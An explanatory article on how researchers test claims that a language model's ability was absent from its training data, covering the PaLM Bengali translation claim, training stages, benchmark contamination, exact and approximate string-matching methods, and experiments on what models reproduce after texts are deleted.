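# Checking whether a capability was absent from a language model's training data

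## What claims of emergence say about training data

Developers train a language model by adjusting numbers called parameters, which start out random, until the model predicts the next word well across an enormous amount of text. They don't program in individual abilities such as translating, adding numbers or writing code, and find them by testing the model after training. Researchers and journalists call some of these abilities emergent, often implying that nobody trained the model for them.

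A claim that a capability emerged is partly a claim about the training data, meaning everything the developers trained the model on. Someone who has the data can check that part. Researchers search the data for matching strings or for passages with a similar meaning. They also estimate which documents influenced an answer, and sometimes train a second model without part of the text. If a company keeps its data secret, outsiders can only test the finished model. All of these methods miss things, so an empty search result does not prove that the capability was absent from the data.

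In a keynote at Google's developer conference, Pichai (2022), the company's chief executive, presented PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. Google's presenters gave PaLM two sample questions in Bengali, with answers in Bengali and English, then asked it in Bengali about popular pizza toppings in New York City. It answered correctly in Bengali. Pichai was impressed because, he said, PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", meaning sentences paired with their translations.

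Pichai's statement is true only if no document in PaLM's training data contains a Bengali sentence together with its English translation. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched that data, which ran to 780 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). They used one program to find passages that mix English with another language, and a second to pair sentences with matching meanings. They found more than 30 million translation pairs in 44 languages, of which 43,046 were Bengali and English. The search could not detect translations shorter than a sentence, so the true number is probably higher. Some of the Bengali pairs may also be mistakes, since the researchers checked only a sample of English and French passages by hand, but all 43,046 would have to be mistakes for Pichai's statement to be true.

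In a 2023 broadcast of *60 Minutes*, the narrator said that a Google program had adapted on its own to the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know" (CBS News, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*). According to BuzzFeed News, Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Bengali made up 0.026% of PaLM's training data. If that share is measured in tokens, it is about 200 million tokens. A Google spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. The spokesperson said Google had trained it to complete sentences in many languages, but not to translate or answer questions.

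The broadcast's claim about Bengali text and Pichai's claim about translated sentences are both false. The spokesperson's claim is mostly about what Google set out to teach, and it may well be true. Briakou and colleagues describe the translations as incidental because nobody put them in the data to teach translation, but PaLM still trained on them. A count of pairs cannot show whether they account for PaLM's ability to translate Bengali. It does establish exposure, which means the presence in the training data of anything from which the model could have learned the behaviour.

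### Stages of training, and who can look

Google trained PaLM on a single mixture of social media conversations, web pages, books, code, Wikipedia and news. Developers now usually train models in several stages with different data in each, so a claim that a model "was never trained on" something can be true of one stage and false of another.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published the data for every training stage. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining stage of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, drawn largely from web crawls and academic papers. Midtraining follows, with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The model then trains on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on its size, to learn to handle long documents. The remaining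 stages are called post-training. The model first imitates instruction examples, which are requests with good responses. It next trains on preference data, which pairs a better and a worse response to the same request. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the developers' software rewards successful attempts.

Post-training uses relatively little data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts it at 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3, less than 1% of the total. This data can still include practice material for particular tests. The same paper notes that the post-training data of SmolLM3, another model with published data, include synthetic questions derived from the training set of GSM8K, a well-known collection of school mathematics problems. The training stages also overlap in content. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction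 examples and written-out reasoning into midtraining to prepare their model for later training. Someone who searches only the pretraining text, or only the post-training sets, can easily miss relevant material.

Training data can also contain the test items themselves, or equivalents of them, which is called contamination. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. The Olmo team had reported scores on that benchmark and has since corrected the error. Contamination is narrower than exposure, because a model can learn to solve logic puzzles from a puzzle magazine that contains none of the ZebraLogic items.

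Anyone could have found the ZebraLogic items, because Olmo 3 is an open-data model, as are Marin, Apertus and K2-V2, which means its training data are public. For many other models described as open, such as Qwen 3, the developers release the weights but do not disclose the training data. Developers of closed models such as ChatGPT release neither. PaLM's data were never public, so an outsider who doubted Pichai's statement in 2022 could not check it, and the refutation had to come from people with access to the data.

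Undisclosed data can also distort experiments on open-weight models. Ettinger and colleagues point to reinforcement learning studies in which meaningless rewards improved a model's scores as much as correct ones did. That can happen when the midtraining data already contain the evaluation. A researcher unaware of those data could conclude that reinforcement learning had produced a new ability.

### Six senses of "emergent"

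The word "emergence" comes from the study of complex systems, where the behaviour of a whole is hard to work out from its parts. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that in this older sense every ability of a neural network is emergent, since developers design only the training procedure and the basic structure. Writers on language models usually mean something more specific, but their definitions differ.

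Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, found four uses in the research literature and split one of them into two readings, which gives six definitions:

| A property is emergent if... | What this requires of the training data |
|---|---|
| the model has it although nobody explicitly trained the model for it | Unclear; the last two definitions are readings of this one |
| the model learned it from the pretraining data | Evidence for it was present |
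| larger models have it and smaller models lack it | Nothing |
| it appears with size suddenly and unpredictably | Nothing |
| the model had no training data for it | Evidence for it was absent |
| the developers did not know that they were training for it | Nothing; the evidence may well be present |

Bommasani and colleagues (2021) associated emergence with a lack of explicit training. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, and they described this ability, known as few-shot learning, as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". Deshpande and colleagues (2023) used the word in almost the opposite way, for the benefits of pretraining. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), defines emergence by model size. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer,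 Miranda and Koyejo, treats suddenness and unpredictability as the features that make emergence interesting.

Only one of the six definitions of emergence requires that the model had no training data for the property. This can be called emergence without exposure, and Rogers and Luccioni argue that nobody has yet shown a case of it. The two definitions about size describe emergence with scale, and an ability can meet them even when the training data are full of examples. Three-digit addition is a standard case. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of such arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. Yet sums are common on the web. Rogers and Luccioni point out that if a small and a large model both train on text that resembles the test, the large one should do better anyway, because it has more capacity to learn from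 that text.

The definition based on the developers' ignorance is an even weaker claim about training data. Under it, ChatGPT's plausible-looking chess moves would be emergent until someone at OpenAI noticed how many records of chess games the web contains, even though noticing this would not change the model.

Writers switch from one sense of emergence to another. Wei and colleagues define emergence by model size alone, but in their discussion they add that the few-shot tasks "are not explicitly included in pre-training". That is a claim about the data, and their evidence, which consists of curves of performance against size, doesn't show what the data contained. The *60 Minutes* narrator also switched, describing skills that AI systems "weren't expected to have" and, two sentences later, a language that the program "was not trained to know". A developer's surprise is poor evidence that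 a capability was absent from the data when the data run to hundreds of billions of tokens, because no developer has read them.

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the sudden jumps in ability seen as models scale come from how tests are scored. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, roughly independently, and the test gives credit only when all L tokens are right, the score is about p^L. For an answer of five tokens, a rise in p from 0.5 to 0.9 takes the score from 3% to 59%, so steady progress looks like a sudden jump. More than 92% of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that people usually want an exactly right answer, and that some tasks jump even with partial credit. Wei also saw no substantial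 evidence that the smoother scoring methods could predict the jumps in advance, and CSET notes that researchers devised these methods after the jumps were known. Smooth and sudden improvement are equally compatible with training data full of examples, so neither argument helps establish whether a capability was absent from that data.

### Four things that might be absent

In the claim "It was not in the training data", "it" can mean several things. An exercise from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, helps distinguish them. The exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, so that `[1, [2, [3, 4]], 5]` becomes `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]`.

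The narrowest claim is that the training data lacked the exact text of a test item, such as the benchmark sentence "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure", with or without its reference solution. A training item is an exact duplicate if it contains the test item word for word, apart from formatting, and a near-duplicate if a variable has been renamed or a few words changed. Developers mainly look for these duplicates when they try to keep test items out of their training data.

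Training data can contain an equivalent of a test item without containing its text. Spiesberger and colleagues found one for this exercise in Olmo 3's midtraining data. It is a Python function with a short description of its input ("a list that may contain other lists") and its output. The benchmark's solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists and works through it, while the function in the training data calls itself whenever it reaches a list inside the list. The wording and method differ, but a model that learns to write this function can solve the benchmark's exercise. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item.

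Even if every such function were also missing, the data might still hold other examples of the task. A forum answer might show how to flatten a list nested only one level deep, with two loops and no recursion. A tutorial might print a nested list and its flattened version without any code. Neither example contains the general solution, but a model trained on a few thousand like them has had a good deal of practice at flattening.

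The widest category is any evidence from which the model could have learned the ability. Here it would include explanations of recursion, programs that walk through nested folders, documentation for the Python command that checks whether something is a list, and ordinary English uses of the word "flatten". No one would claim that a modern training corpus lacks all of these. A model that had seen them but no flattening at all would have had to combine them itself, which many people would find impressive, but it would still have had exposure in this widest sense.

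A corpus that lacks all evidence of a task must also lack examples, equivalents and the exact text. But showing that the benchmark's exact text is missing does not show that equivalents, examples or other evidence are missing too. The boundaries between these categories are also unclear. A function that flattens nested tuples instead of lists is arguably an equivalent item, since the same few lines solve both problems, but a stricter reader would call it another example of the task.

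Taken literally, emergence without exposure requires that nothing in the training data helped the model learn the capability. This is a very demanding standard, and perhaps no capability meets it. A model starts as random numbers, so everything it can do after training comes from its data and the training procedure, and some part of the data will nearly always have helped. The claims people care about tend to be more modest. Pichai claimed that PaLM had no examples of the task, which would be translated sentences, but had plenty of other evidence from Bengali and English text. That claim is meaningful and would have been remarkable if true, and a person can look for translated sentences in the training data.

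### What a failed search supports

A claim that something is absent from a corpus applies to every document in it, so a single counterexample refutes the claim, even if the search was not thorough. Briakou and colleagues could therefore refute such a claim about translations in PaLM's data without trying to find all of them.

The counterexample has to be genuine. For each test item in five datasets, Spiesberger and colleagues used a language model to judge which of a hundred candidate passages were duplicates. On 190 pairs that the researchers had labelled by hand, the model wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. At that rate, a hundred unrelated passages would yield five or six false matches, so the researchers had a second, stronger model recheck everything the first had flagged. For a single disputed claim, it is simpler to read the passage. Anyone who knows a little Python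 can confirm that the function in Olmo 3's data flattens a nested list.

Finding nothing is much harder to interpret. It depends on the recall of the search, which is the share of the relevant items present that the search finds. Suppose the data contain n relevant items and the search catches each with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that it misses all of them is then

(1 − r)^n

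An empty search result multiplies the odds that the items are absent by 1/p, where p is the probability that the search would miss all of them if they were present. If there is a single item to find, a search with 90% recall raises the odds tenfold, and one with 1% recall raises them by only about 1%.

A search for duplicates can realistically have a recall of only 1%. Searching a whole pretraining corpus by meaning takes a lot of compute, so Spiesberger and colleagues searched a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining data, along with the whole of the post-training sets they examined. They found no duplicates of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems in story form, in either. This is fairly strong evidence that the post-training sets contain none. But even if the search recognised every duplicate in the 1% sample, it would miss a single duplicate in the pretraining data 99% of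 the time. It would miss all of a hundred duplicates 37% of the time, and all of three hundred about 5% of the time. MuSR duplicates are therefore unlikely to be common in the pretraining data, but there could still be a few dozen. At one point the paper nonetheless states that MuSR has no natural duplicates in the Olmo 3 corpus, which the sample is too small to establish.

Recall also depends on how many candidates a search checks. For CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, Spiesberger and colleagues ranked the training passages by similarity to each problem. They found duplicates for 28.4% of the problems when they counted only the closest passage, and for 75.9% when they counted the closest hundred. A researcher who had stopped at the closest match would have wrongly declared nearly half of the problems free of duplicates. Even the higher figure is a minimum, since the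 judge missed 30.4% of one class of CodeForces duplicates in the hand-labelled sample.

Recall is difficult to measure because the researcher needs a set of relevant items already known to be in the data. The hand-labelled pairs can be used to measure the judge's recall but not the ranking's, because human readers never saw duplicates that ranked too low to become candidates.

A search can have excellent recall for one kind of evidence and almost none for another. A program that scans all of Olmo 3's data for the MBPP sentence will find practically every verbatim copy, but it will always miss the recursive function in the midtraining data. When developers report that they searched for a test item and found nothing, the natural reading is that the exact text was missing, and perhaps its near-duplicates. Finding other examples of the task takes a different search, which has its own recall.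 Recall can't be measured for evidence in the widest sense, because nobody can list in advance what the search should look for.

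## How exact and approximate string matching work

String matching looks for a test item in training data by comparing characters or words and ignoring what they mean. Of the ways to search for a test item, it takes the least compute. Developers use it before training to remove documents that contain test items, which is called decontamination. They also use it after training to identify items the model may have seen and report a separate score for the rest.

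### Exact matching step by step

A program first normalises both texts so that copies that differ only in formatting become identical. It might convert capitals to lowercase and remove punctuation. For GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI removed every space and symbol, leaving only letters and digits. Without this step, the program misses some matches. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched raw text in *Infini-gram mini*, so a question printed in capitals did not match the same question in lowercase.

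The program then cuts the test item into overlapping n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. "The cat sat on the mat" contains four 3-grams, the first two being "the cat sat" and "cat sat on". Some developers use runs of characters instead. The program looks up each n-gram in an index of the training data and records whether it occurs there.

The last step is to decide how many matches make an item contaminated. Xu and colleagues took the 50-character substrings that start at each word of an item and computed

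η = (substrings that occur somewhere in the corpus) / (all substrings of the item)

They called an item dirty if η was at least 80%, clean if it was below 20%, and suspicious in between.

The results of n-gram matching depend heavily on n. A problem in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, begins "The sum of two numbers is 25 and their difference is 11". *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) reports finding the same problem with different numbers in a web corpus: "The sum of two numbers is 139 while their difference is 19". Anyone who can solve one can solve the other, so a good search would flag the web sentence. It would ignore "The sum of two numbers is even if both are odd", which does not pose the problem. The table shows how many n-grams of the MATH sentence occur in each of the other two.

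| n | n-grams in the MATH sentence | Found in the version with new numbers | Found in the sentence about odd numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the program flags any sentence that contains at least 40% of the n-grams. With n = 2 or 3, it flags both sentences, and the one about odd numbers is a false alarm. With n = 4 or more, it flags neither, so it misses the real match. A threshold of 50% with n = 3 happens to separate the two, but nobody knows the right threshold for each sentence in advance.

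False alarms are more common in a large corpus because the matching n-grams can come from unrelated documents. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) measured how much new text overlaps with old text by chance. They held out documents from the Pile, a public training corpus, and removed training documents that overlapped too much with them. For each token in the held-out documents, they found the longest run of immediately preceding tokens that also appeared in the remaining 360 billion tokens. The run was at least four tokens long at more than 90% of positions, and the median was six. A match of five or six tokens is therefore very weak evidence of contamination.

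A large n causes misses because changing one word breaks every n-gram that contains it. Fifty characters hold about nine English words, so a 40-word question has roughly 32 nine-word sequences. Changing one word in the middle breaks nine of them. This lowers η, the share that match, from 100% to 72%, and the question no longer counts as dirty.

Even a long exact match can be hard to classify. Liu and colleagues note that an identical sentence may be contamination, or it may be a quotation that would also appear in ordinary use.

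### Indexes for trillions of tokens

Scanning a trillion tokens for each n-gram search would take too long, so researchers build an index once and then query it. A simple index would list every n-gram with its count. Liu and colleagues estimate that such a list would take up 28 terabytes for n = 5 and a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, and searching for longer sequences would require another list. Their system, infini-gram, instead uses a suffix array, which handles sequences of any length.

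A suffix array comes from sorting all the endings of a text alphabetically. "To be or not to be" has six endings, one starting at each word:

| Row | Starts at word | Ending | Word before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | be | to |
| 2 | 2 | be or not to be | to |
| 3 | 4 | not to be | or |
| 4 | 3 | or not to be | be |
| 5 | 5 | to be | not |
| 6 | 1 | to be or not to be | (none) |

The suffix array is the second column: 6, 2, 4, 3, 5, 1. Wherever a phrase occurs in the text, it begins one of the endings, and sorting puts endings that begin alike next to each other. The phrase "to be" begins the endings in rows 5 and 6, so it occurs twice, at words 5 and 1. To find those rows, the program compares the phrase with the ending in the middle of the list, keeps the half where the phrase would be, and repeats. Each step halves the list, so about 40 steps are enough for 1.4 trillion tokens.

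Infini-gram stores two bytes for each token and five for its place in the sorted list. The index for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens took up about 10 terabytes, and one computer with 128 processor cores built it in about two days. A query takes under 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase. Liu and colleagues indexed four public corpora with 5 trillion tokens in total.

To search still larger collections, Xu and colleagues used an FM-index, a compressed structure that biologists use to search genomes. It replaces the text with the last column of the table, which lists the word before each ending. (The real structure also has a row for an end marker.) That column compresses well because similar endings tend to follow the same word, just as the two endings that start with "be" both follow "to".

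A search in an FM-index runs backwards, from the last word of the phrase to the first. To count "to be", the program takes the rows that begin with "be", which are rows 1 and 2, and counts how often "to" appears in their last column, which is again two. For a longer phrase, it moves to the rows that begin with "to be" and repeats the step with the preceding word until it reaches the first word. Infini-gram mini does this with single bytes instead of words. It saves more space by keeping only every 32nd entry of the suffix array and working out the others when it needs them.

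The resulting index is 44% the size of the text and about 7% the size of a full suffix array. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of text in 50 days on a single machine, and they estimate that 75 machines would have needed 19 hours. The smaller index is slower to query. Counting a string of up to ten characters takes up to 0.4 seconds, and counting one of 1,000 characters takes 25 seconds in the largest corpus.

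Both systems can also retrieve the documents that contain a match, so a researcher can read them.

### What the search found in 24 benchmarks

Xu and colleagues searched for items from 24 benchmarks in the Pile, which contains text up to 2020, and in DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus with text up to 2022. They also searched recent releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used at most 1,000 items per benchmark and looked for the question or, in reading tests, the passage the questions are about. The table gives the percentage of dirty items for nine of the benchmarks.

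| Benchmark | Pile | DCLM-baseline | Crawl of January 2025 | Next crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 30.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
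| MBPP (short Python tasks) | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The SQuAD figure may overstate contamination because a corpus can contain the benchmark's Wikipedia passages without its questions about them. The 2024 AIME problems could not appear in the two older corpora, but three of the 30 were in the January 2025 crawl. SQuAD's figure rose from 2.7% to 33.0% between one crawl and the next, so a clean result for one web snapshot is poor evidence about another.

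A language model sorted the dirty items by what the matching documents contained. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of them appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and 10.9% appeared without an answer. In the January 2025 crawl, 30.2% appeared without an answer. False alarms made up 1% to 3% of dirty items and came mostly from very short questions. For example, the commonsense test question "Where do you buy vegetables?" matched an unrelated line of dialogue.

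Some of the copies predated the benchmark, because its makers took the questions from the web. Others came from online quizzes that reused benchmark questions and from papers that printed one as an example.

These percentages describe public collections of text. A developer who draws on the same crawls may filter out many of the copies or add new ones from other sources. The low figures, including MBPP's, are also weaker evidence than the high ones, because an exact search misses equivalents such as the recursive function in Olmo 3's data.

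### Checks that developers have published

In 2020, OpenAI treated a test item as possibly leaked to GPT-3 if any 13 consecutive words from it appeared in the training data. For GPT-4, it drew three random 50-character substrings from each item and counted a match if any of them appeared in a training document. In 2024, for Llama 3, Meta measured the share of an item's tokens that lay inside an 8-token run also present in the training data, with a different threshold for each benchmark. None of these rules would flag the MATH problem with new numbers, because the longest run the two versions share is "The sum of two numbers is", which is six words and 25 characters.

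OpenAI did not check the data for GPT-4's reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training stage, because it considered so small a dataset unlikely to contain any particular question. That reasoning can fail, since about half of the ZebraLogic test set was in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data.

Developers now publish such checks in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic described its procedure in the November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5. For tests made of short questions and answers, it removed documents that contained at least five exact question-answer pairs, so this rule alone would keep a page with four. For longer test items, it removed documents whose 20-token runs overlapped with an evaluation by more than 40%. It also removed documents with canary strings, which are arbitrary sequences of characters that benchmark makers put in their files so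 developers can find and exclude those files.

The rule for long items tolerates only a little rewording. Suppose the 40% is a share of the runs in the test item. An item of 200 tokens has 181 runs of 20 tokens, and a changed token breaks up to 20 of them. Changing six tokens spread through the text, or 3% of the total, can break 120 runs, which leaves 34% intact and puts the copy below the threshold.

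Anthropic's staff then searched the remaining data for fragments of the benchmarks. They found little contamination for many tests, but rephrased AIME questions remained, along with official solutions and model-written answers. One sign of this contamination was Claude's response to a question that asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a probability. Its working led to 27903/32768, which would make the sum 60,671, but it then gave the correct answer, 237.

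Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, refers readers to this procedure and adds that decontamination "is not an exact science". The card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic searched the full pretraining data for exact matches to items with distinctive answers from CharXiv Reasoning, a test about charts in scientific papers. Most of the question-answer pairs were still there after decontamination.

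Anthropic then changed 100 of the CharXiv questions or charts so that the answers were different, and Claude Mythos Preview scored higher on the changed items than on the originals. The company concluded that contamination was unlikely to explain much of the score. It could not easily write such variants for MMMU-Pro, another test with images. Many of that benchmark's images were in the training data, so the company left the results out.

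The same card reports signs of memorisation in SWE-bench, a set of software tasks from public code repositories. A Claude model compared each of the tested model's solutions with the reference solution and estimated the probability that the solution was memorised. At the company's usual cutoff, 8% to 15% of the tasks in each version of the benchmark counted as suspicious. Excluding them reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points.

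Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has no section on decontamination. It mentions deduplication and classification of the training data but gives no details. Some of the tests it reports avoid contamination by using new material. For example, the makers of DeepSWE wrote its 113 programming tasks from scratch.

The decontamination sections of the earlier cards include no count of removed documents or estimate of recall, so outsiders can't tell how strong the evidence of absence would be if Anthropic searched for something and didn't find it.

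### Allowing for small differences

Approximate matching gives a pair of texts a degree of similarity, so one changed word need not hide a copy. A common measure is Jaccard overlap. If A and B are the sets of words or n-grams in two texts, then

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of elements they share divided by the number that occur in either. The MATH sentence and the version with new numbers each contain 11 different words and share eight, so their overlap is 8/14, or 57%. With 3-grams it is 5/15, or 33%. Jaccard overlap works best for texts of similar length. A ten-word question copied whole into a page of a thousand words has a very low overlap with the page, because nearly all of the page's words are missing from the question.

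Computing the overlap J for every pair of documents in a large corpus would take too long, but MinHash can estimate it quickly. A fixed rule assigns every possible n-gram a random-looking number, and the program keeps only the smallest number in each text. Every n-gram in the two texts combined is equally likely to have the smallest number. If both texts contain that n-gram, their smallest numbers match, and otherwise they differ, so the probability of a match is exactly J. The program repeats this with, say, 128 different rules, and the share of matches estimates J to within a few percentage points.

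A program can then find likely pairs without comparing every text with every other. It might split the 128 numbers into 16 groups of eight and compare two texts only if they agree on a whole group. The chance of that is

1 − (1 − J^8)^16

The chance that MinHash flags a pair of texts is about 95% when their overlap is 80%, but only about 0.2% when it is 33%, as for the two versions of the MATH sentence. Settings like these suit MinHash's usual purpose of removing near-identical web pages from a corpus, but they would nearly always miss the version of the MATH problem with new numbers.

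Edit distance counts the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. The distance between the two versions of the MATH sentence is three if we count whole words, since "25", "and" and "11" change. The distance from the MATH sentence to the one about odd numbers is six, so the measure ranks these pairs correctly. But the standard calculation compares each position in one text with each position in the other, which is far too slow for searching trillions of tokens.

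SoftMatcha 2, the system that found the problem with new numbers, also allows replacements, insertions and deletions, but it charges less for replacing a word with a similar one. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for a text, or here a single word, so that similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings is cosine similarity, which is at most 1. For a query and a candidate phrase of equal length, with similarities c₁, c₂ and so on between the paired words, Yoneda and colleagues define the similarity of the phrases as

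1 − log_β(Σ(β^(1 − cᵢ) − 1) + 1), with β = 10,000

The score for two phrases is close to the lowest similarity between their paired words, and slightly lower if other pairs also differ. For example, "gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63 and "medal" and "medals" have a similarity of 0.85, so "gold medal" and "bronze medals" score 0.62. Each inserted or deleted word lowers the score further, but words that carry little information, such as "the", lower it less.

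SoftMatcha 2 finds phrases similar to a query by building them one word at a time and discarding those that the corpus does not contain. Listing every similar phrase and looking each one up would be impractical, because their number grows exponentially with the length of the query. For "olympics gold medal", SoftMatcha 2 starts with words similar to "olympics" that occur in the corpus. It extends each with words similar to "gold", keeps only the two-word phrases that occur, and then does the same for "medal". With this and two related shortcuts, each extra word in a query multiplies the number of lookups by 2.3 on average, compared with 5.17 without them. Over ten words, the number of lookups grows by a factor of about 4,000 with the shortcuts and about 14 million without them.

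Each lookup uses a suffix array arranged so that the program reads from the disk only once. On FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of exact lookups took at most 0.34 milliseconds, compared with 11 milliseconds for infini-gram, and 95% of soft searches took at most 278 milliseconds. An exact search for "importance of the machine learning" finds 103 occurrences in the corpus but misses the 12,662 occurrences of the same phrase without "the".

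Yoneda and colleagues used the system to search FineWeb-Edu for 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. They cut each question into 10-token substrings and counted a substring as found if the corpus contained a phrase with a similarity to it of at least 0.6. As in the infini-gram mini study, they called a question dirty if at least 80% of its substrings were found. Exact matching flagged 338 questions, and soft matching flagged 36 more. They read all 36 and judged seven to be false alarms.

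Of the 29 real matches, 18 had small changes to the text. For example, the corpus contained an MMLU question about electric circuits with one "in" missing, followed by the answer. The researchers call this group semantic contamination, but the changes they describe, such as an added comma, are typical of near-duplicates. The other 11 were problems with different numbers, including the one from MATH, which came with its solution. Spiesberger and colleagues would call that problem a semantic duplicate. It is also a common type of school exercise, so finding it in a large corpus is not surprising.

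Soft matching thus raised the number of confirmed or presumed copies by about 9%. Many reworded copies may still have gone undetected, because the researchers read only the 36 questions that soft matching had newly flagged. Their check measures false alarms among those questions but does not measure recall.

Similarity between words also differs from similarity in meaning. For the query "olympics gold medalist", the system gives "olympics silver medalist" a score of 84.8% and "olympic gold medallist" a score of 82.0%, although only the second means the same as the query. Because the system compares single words, it cannot match "U.S." with "United States".

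### The need for similar wording

All of these methods rely on finding roughly the same words, or close substitutes, and most also need them in roughly the same order. "Two numbers add up to 25 and differ by 11" is the same problem as the one in MATH, but it is less similar to the benchmark's sentence than the irrelevant sentence about odd numbers is, by three measures. Its word-level edit distance from the benchmark's sentence is nine, compared with six for the irrelevant sentence. Its Jaccard overlap in words is 31%, compared with 38%, and it shares no 3-grams with the benchmark's sentence, compared with four. SoftMatcha 2 can replace "sum" with a similar word or skip "the", but to match this paraphrase it would have to drop and insert several words, with a penalty for each.

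A string search needs a particular text to look for, so it suits checking whether a benchmark question was missing from the data. Pichai's claim about Bengali translations covered every possible pair of sentences, which left no single string to search for.

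## What models learn from text that string matching does not flag

What string matching misses matters mainly if a model can learn a text without seeing exact copies of it. Researchers have tested this by deleting texts from the training data and checking whether a model trained on the remaining data could still produce them, and by training models on reworded test items and checking whether their scores rose.

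### Deleting a text and training again

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, studied what it means for a text to be in the training data. (This is a different Liu from the one who co-wrote *Infini-gram*.) They started from a common definition. A sequence of tokens x is an n-gram member of the training data D if the two share at least one n-gram:

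n-grams(x) ∩ n-grams(D) ≠ ∅

When n equals the length of the sequence, only a complete copy counts as a match. Many decontamination rules require several matches, but this definition requires only one, so it counts more texts as members. A text that doesn't meet it for a small n shares hardly any wording with the data.

The researchers trained models of four sizes, from about 300 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave each model the first 25, and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 sequences. They then deleted these sequences from the data, trained a new model from scratch on the rest, and gave it the same prompts.

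They repeated the experiment with four filters. The exact filter deleted only complete copies of the 50-token sequences. The other three deleted any 50-token passage that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with one of the sequences. The table gives the results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model.

| Filter | Training data deleted | Deleted sequences that the new model still completed |
|---|---|---|
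| Exact (50 tokens) | 0.05% | 40.1% |
| 20 tokens | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 31% | 1.1% |

Results were similar for models of the other sizes, where 40% to 48% of the sequences survived exact removal, and for longer sequences of 100 tokens, where 43% survived.

The researchers trained the new model five times on the same filtered data. In each run, the model could still reproduce between 40% and 44% of the deleted sequences word for word, but which ones varied. Only 23% of the deleted sequences came out in all five runs. Whether a model can reproduce a particular text therefore depends partly on chance, such as the order of the training data.

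These percentages apply to texts that a model had already memorised, which tend to have many near-copies on the web. The percentages would presumably be far lower for ordinary blog paragraphs.

### Why the deleted texts survived

Most of the sequences that survived exact removal had near-duplicates that the filter missed. One began "The Sixth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution reads" and then quoted the amendment. The exact filter deleted only passages with that introduction, so it kept every page that introduced the quotation differently. Another sequence came from a company that sells essays, whose pages all contain the phrase "write a custom essay on" followed by a different topic. The prompt contained the topic, so the model could copy it into a template learned from the other pages.

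Liu and colleagues randomly picked two survivors from each of the three weaker filters and searched the whole training set for passages that differed from them by fewer than 20 token edits. They found near-duplicates of all six.

The texts that passed the strictest filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as the alphabet, the ten times table and lists of numbered headings. Three rough measures showed the shift towards such patterns as the filters became stricter. Two models trained on other data could complete a growing share of the remaining texts, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, classed more of them as simple patterns.

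To continue a few of the published examples, a model has to know facts as well as recognize a pattern. Among those that passed the strictest filter, one lists the first American presidents with their terms of office, and another names the notes of a major scale. The model could have learned these facts from pages that arranged them differently, which no 5-gram filter would detect.

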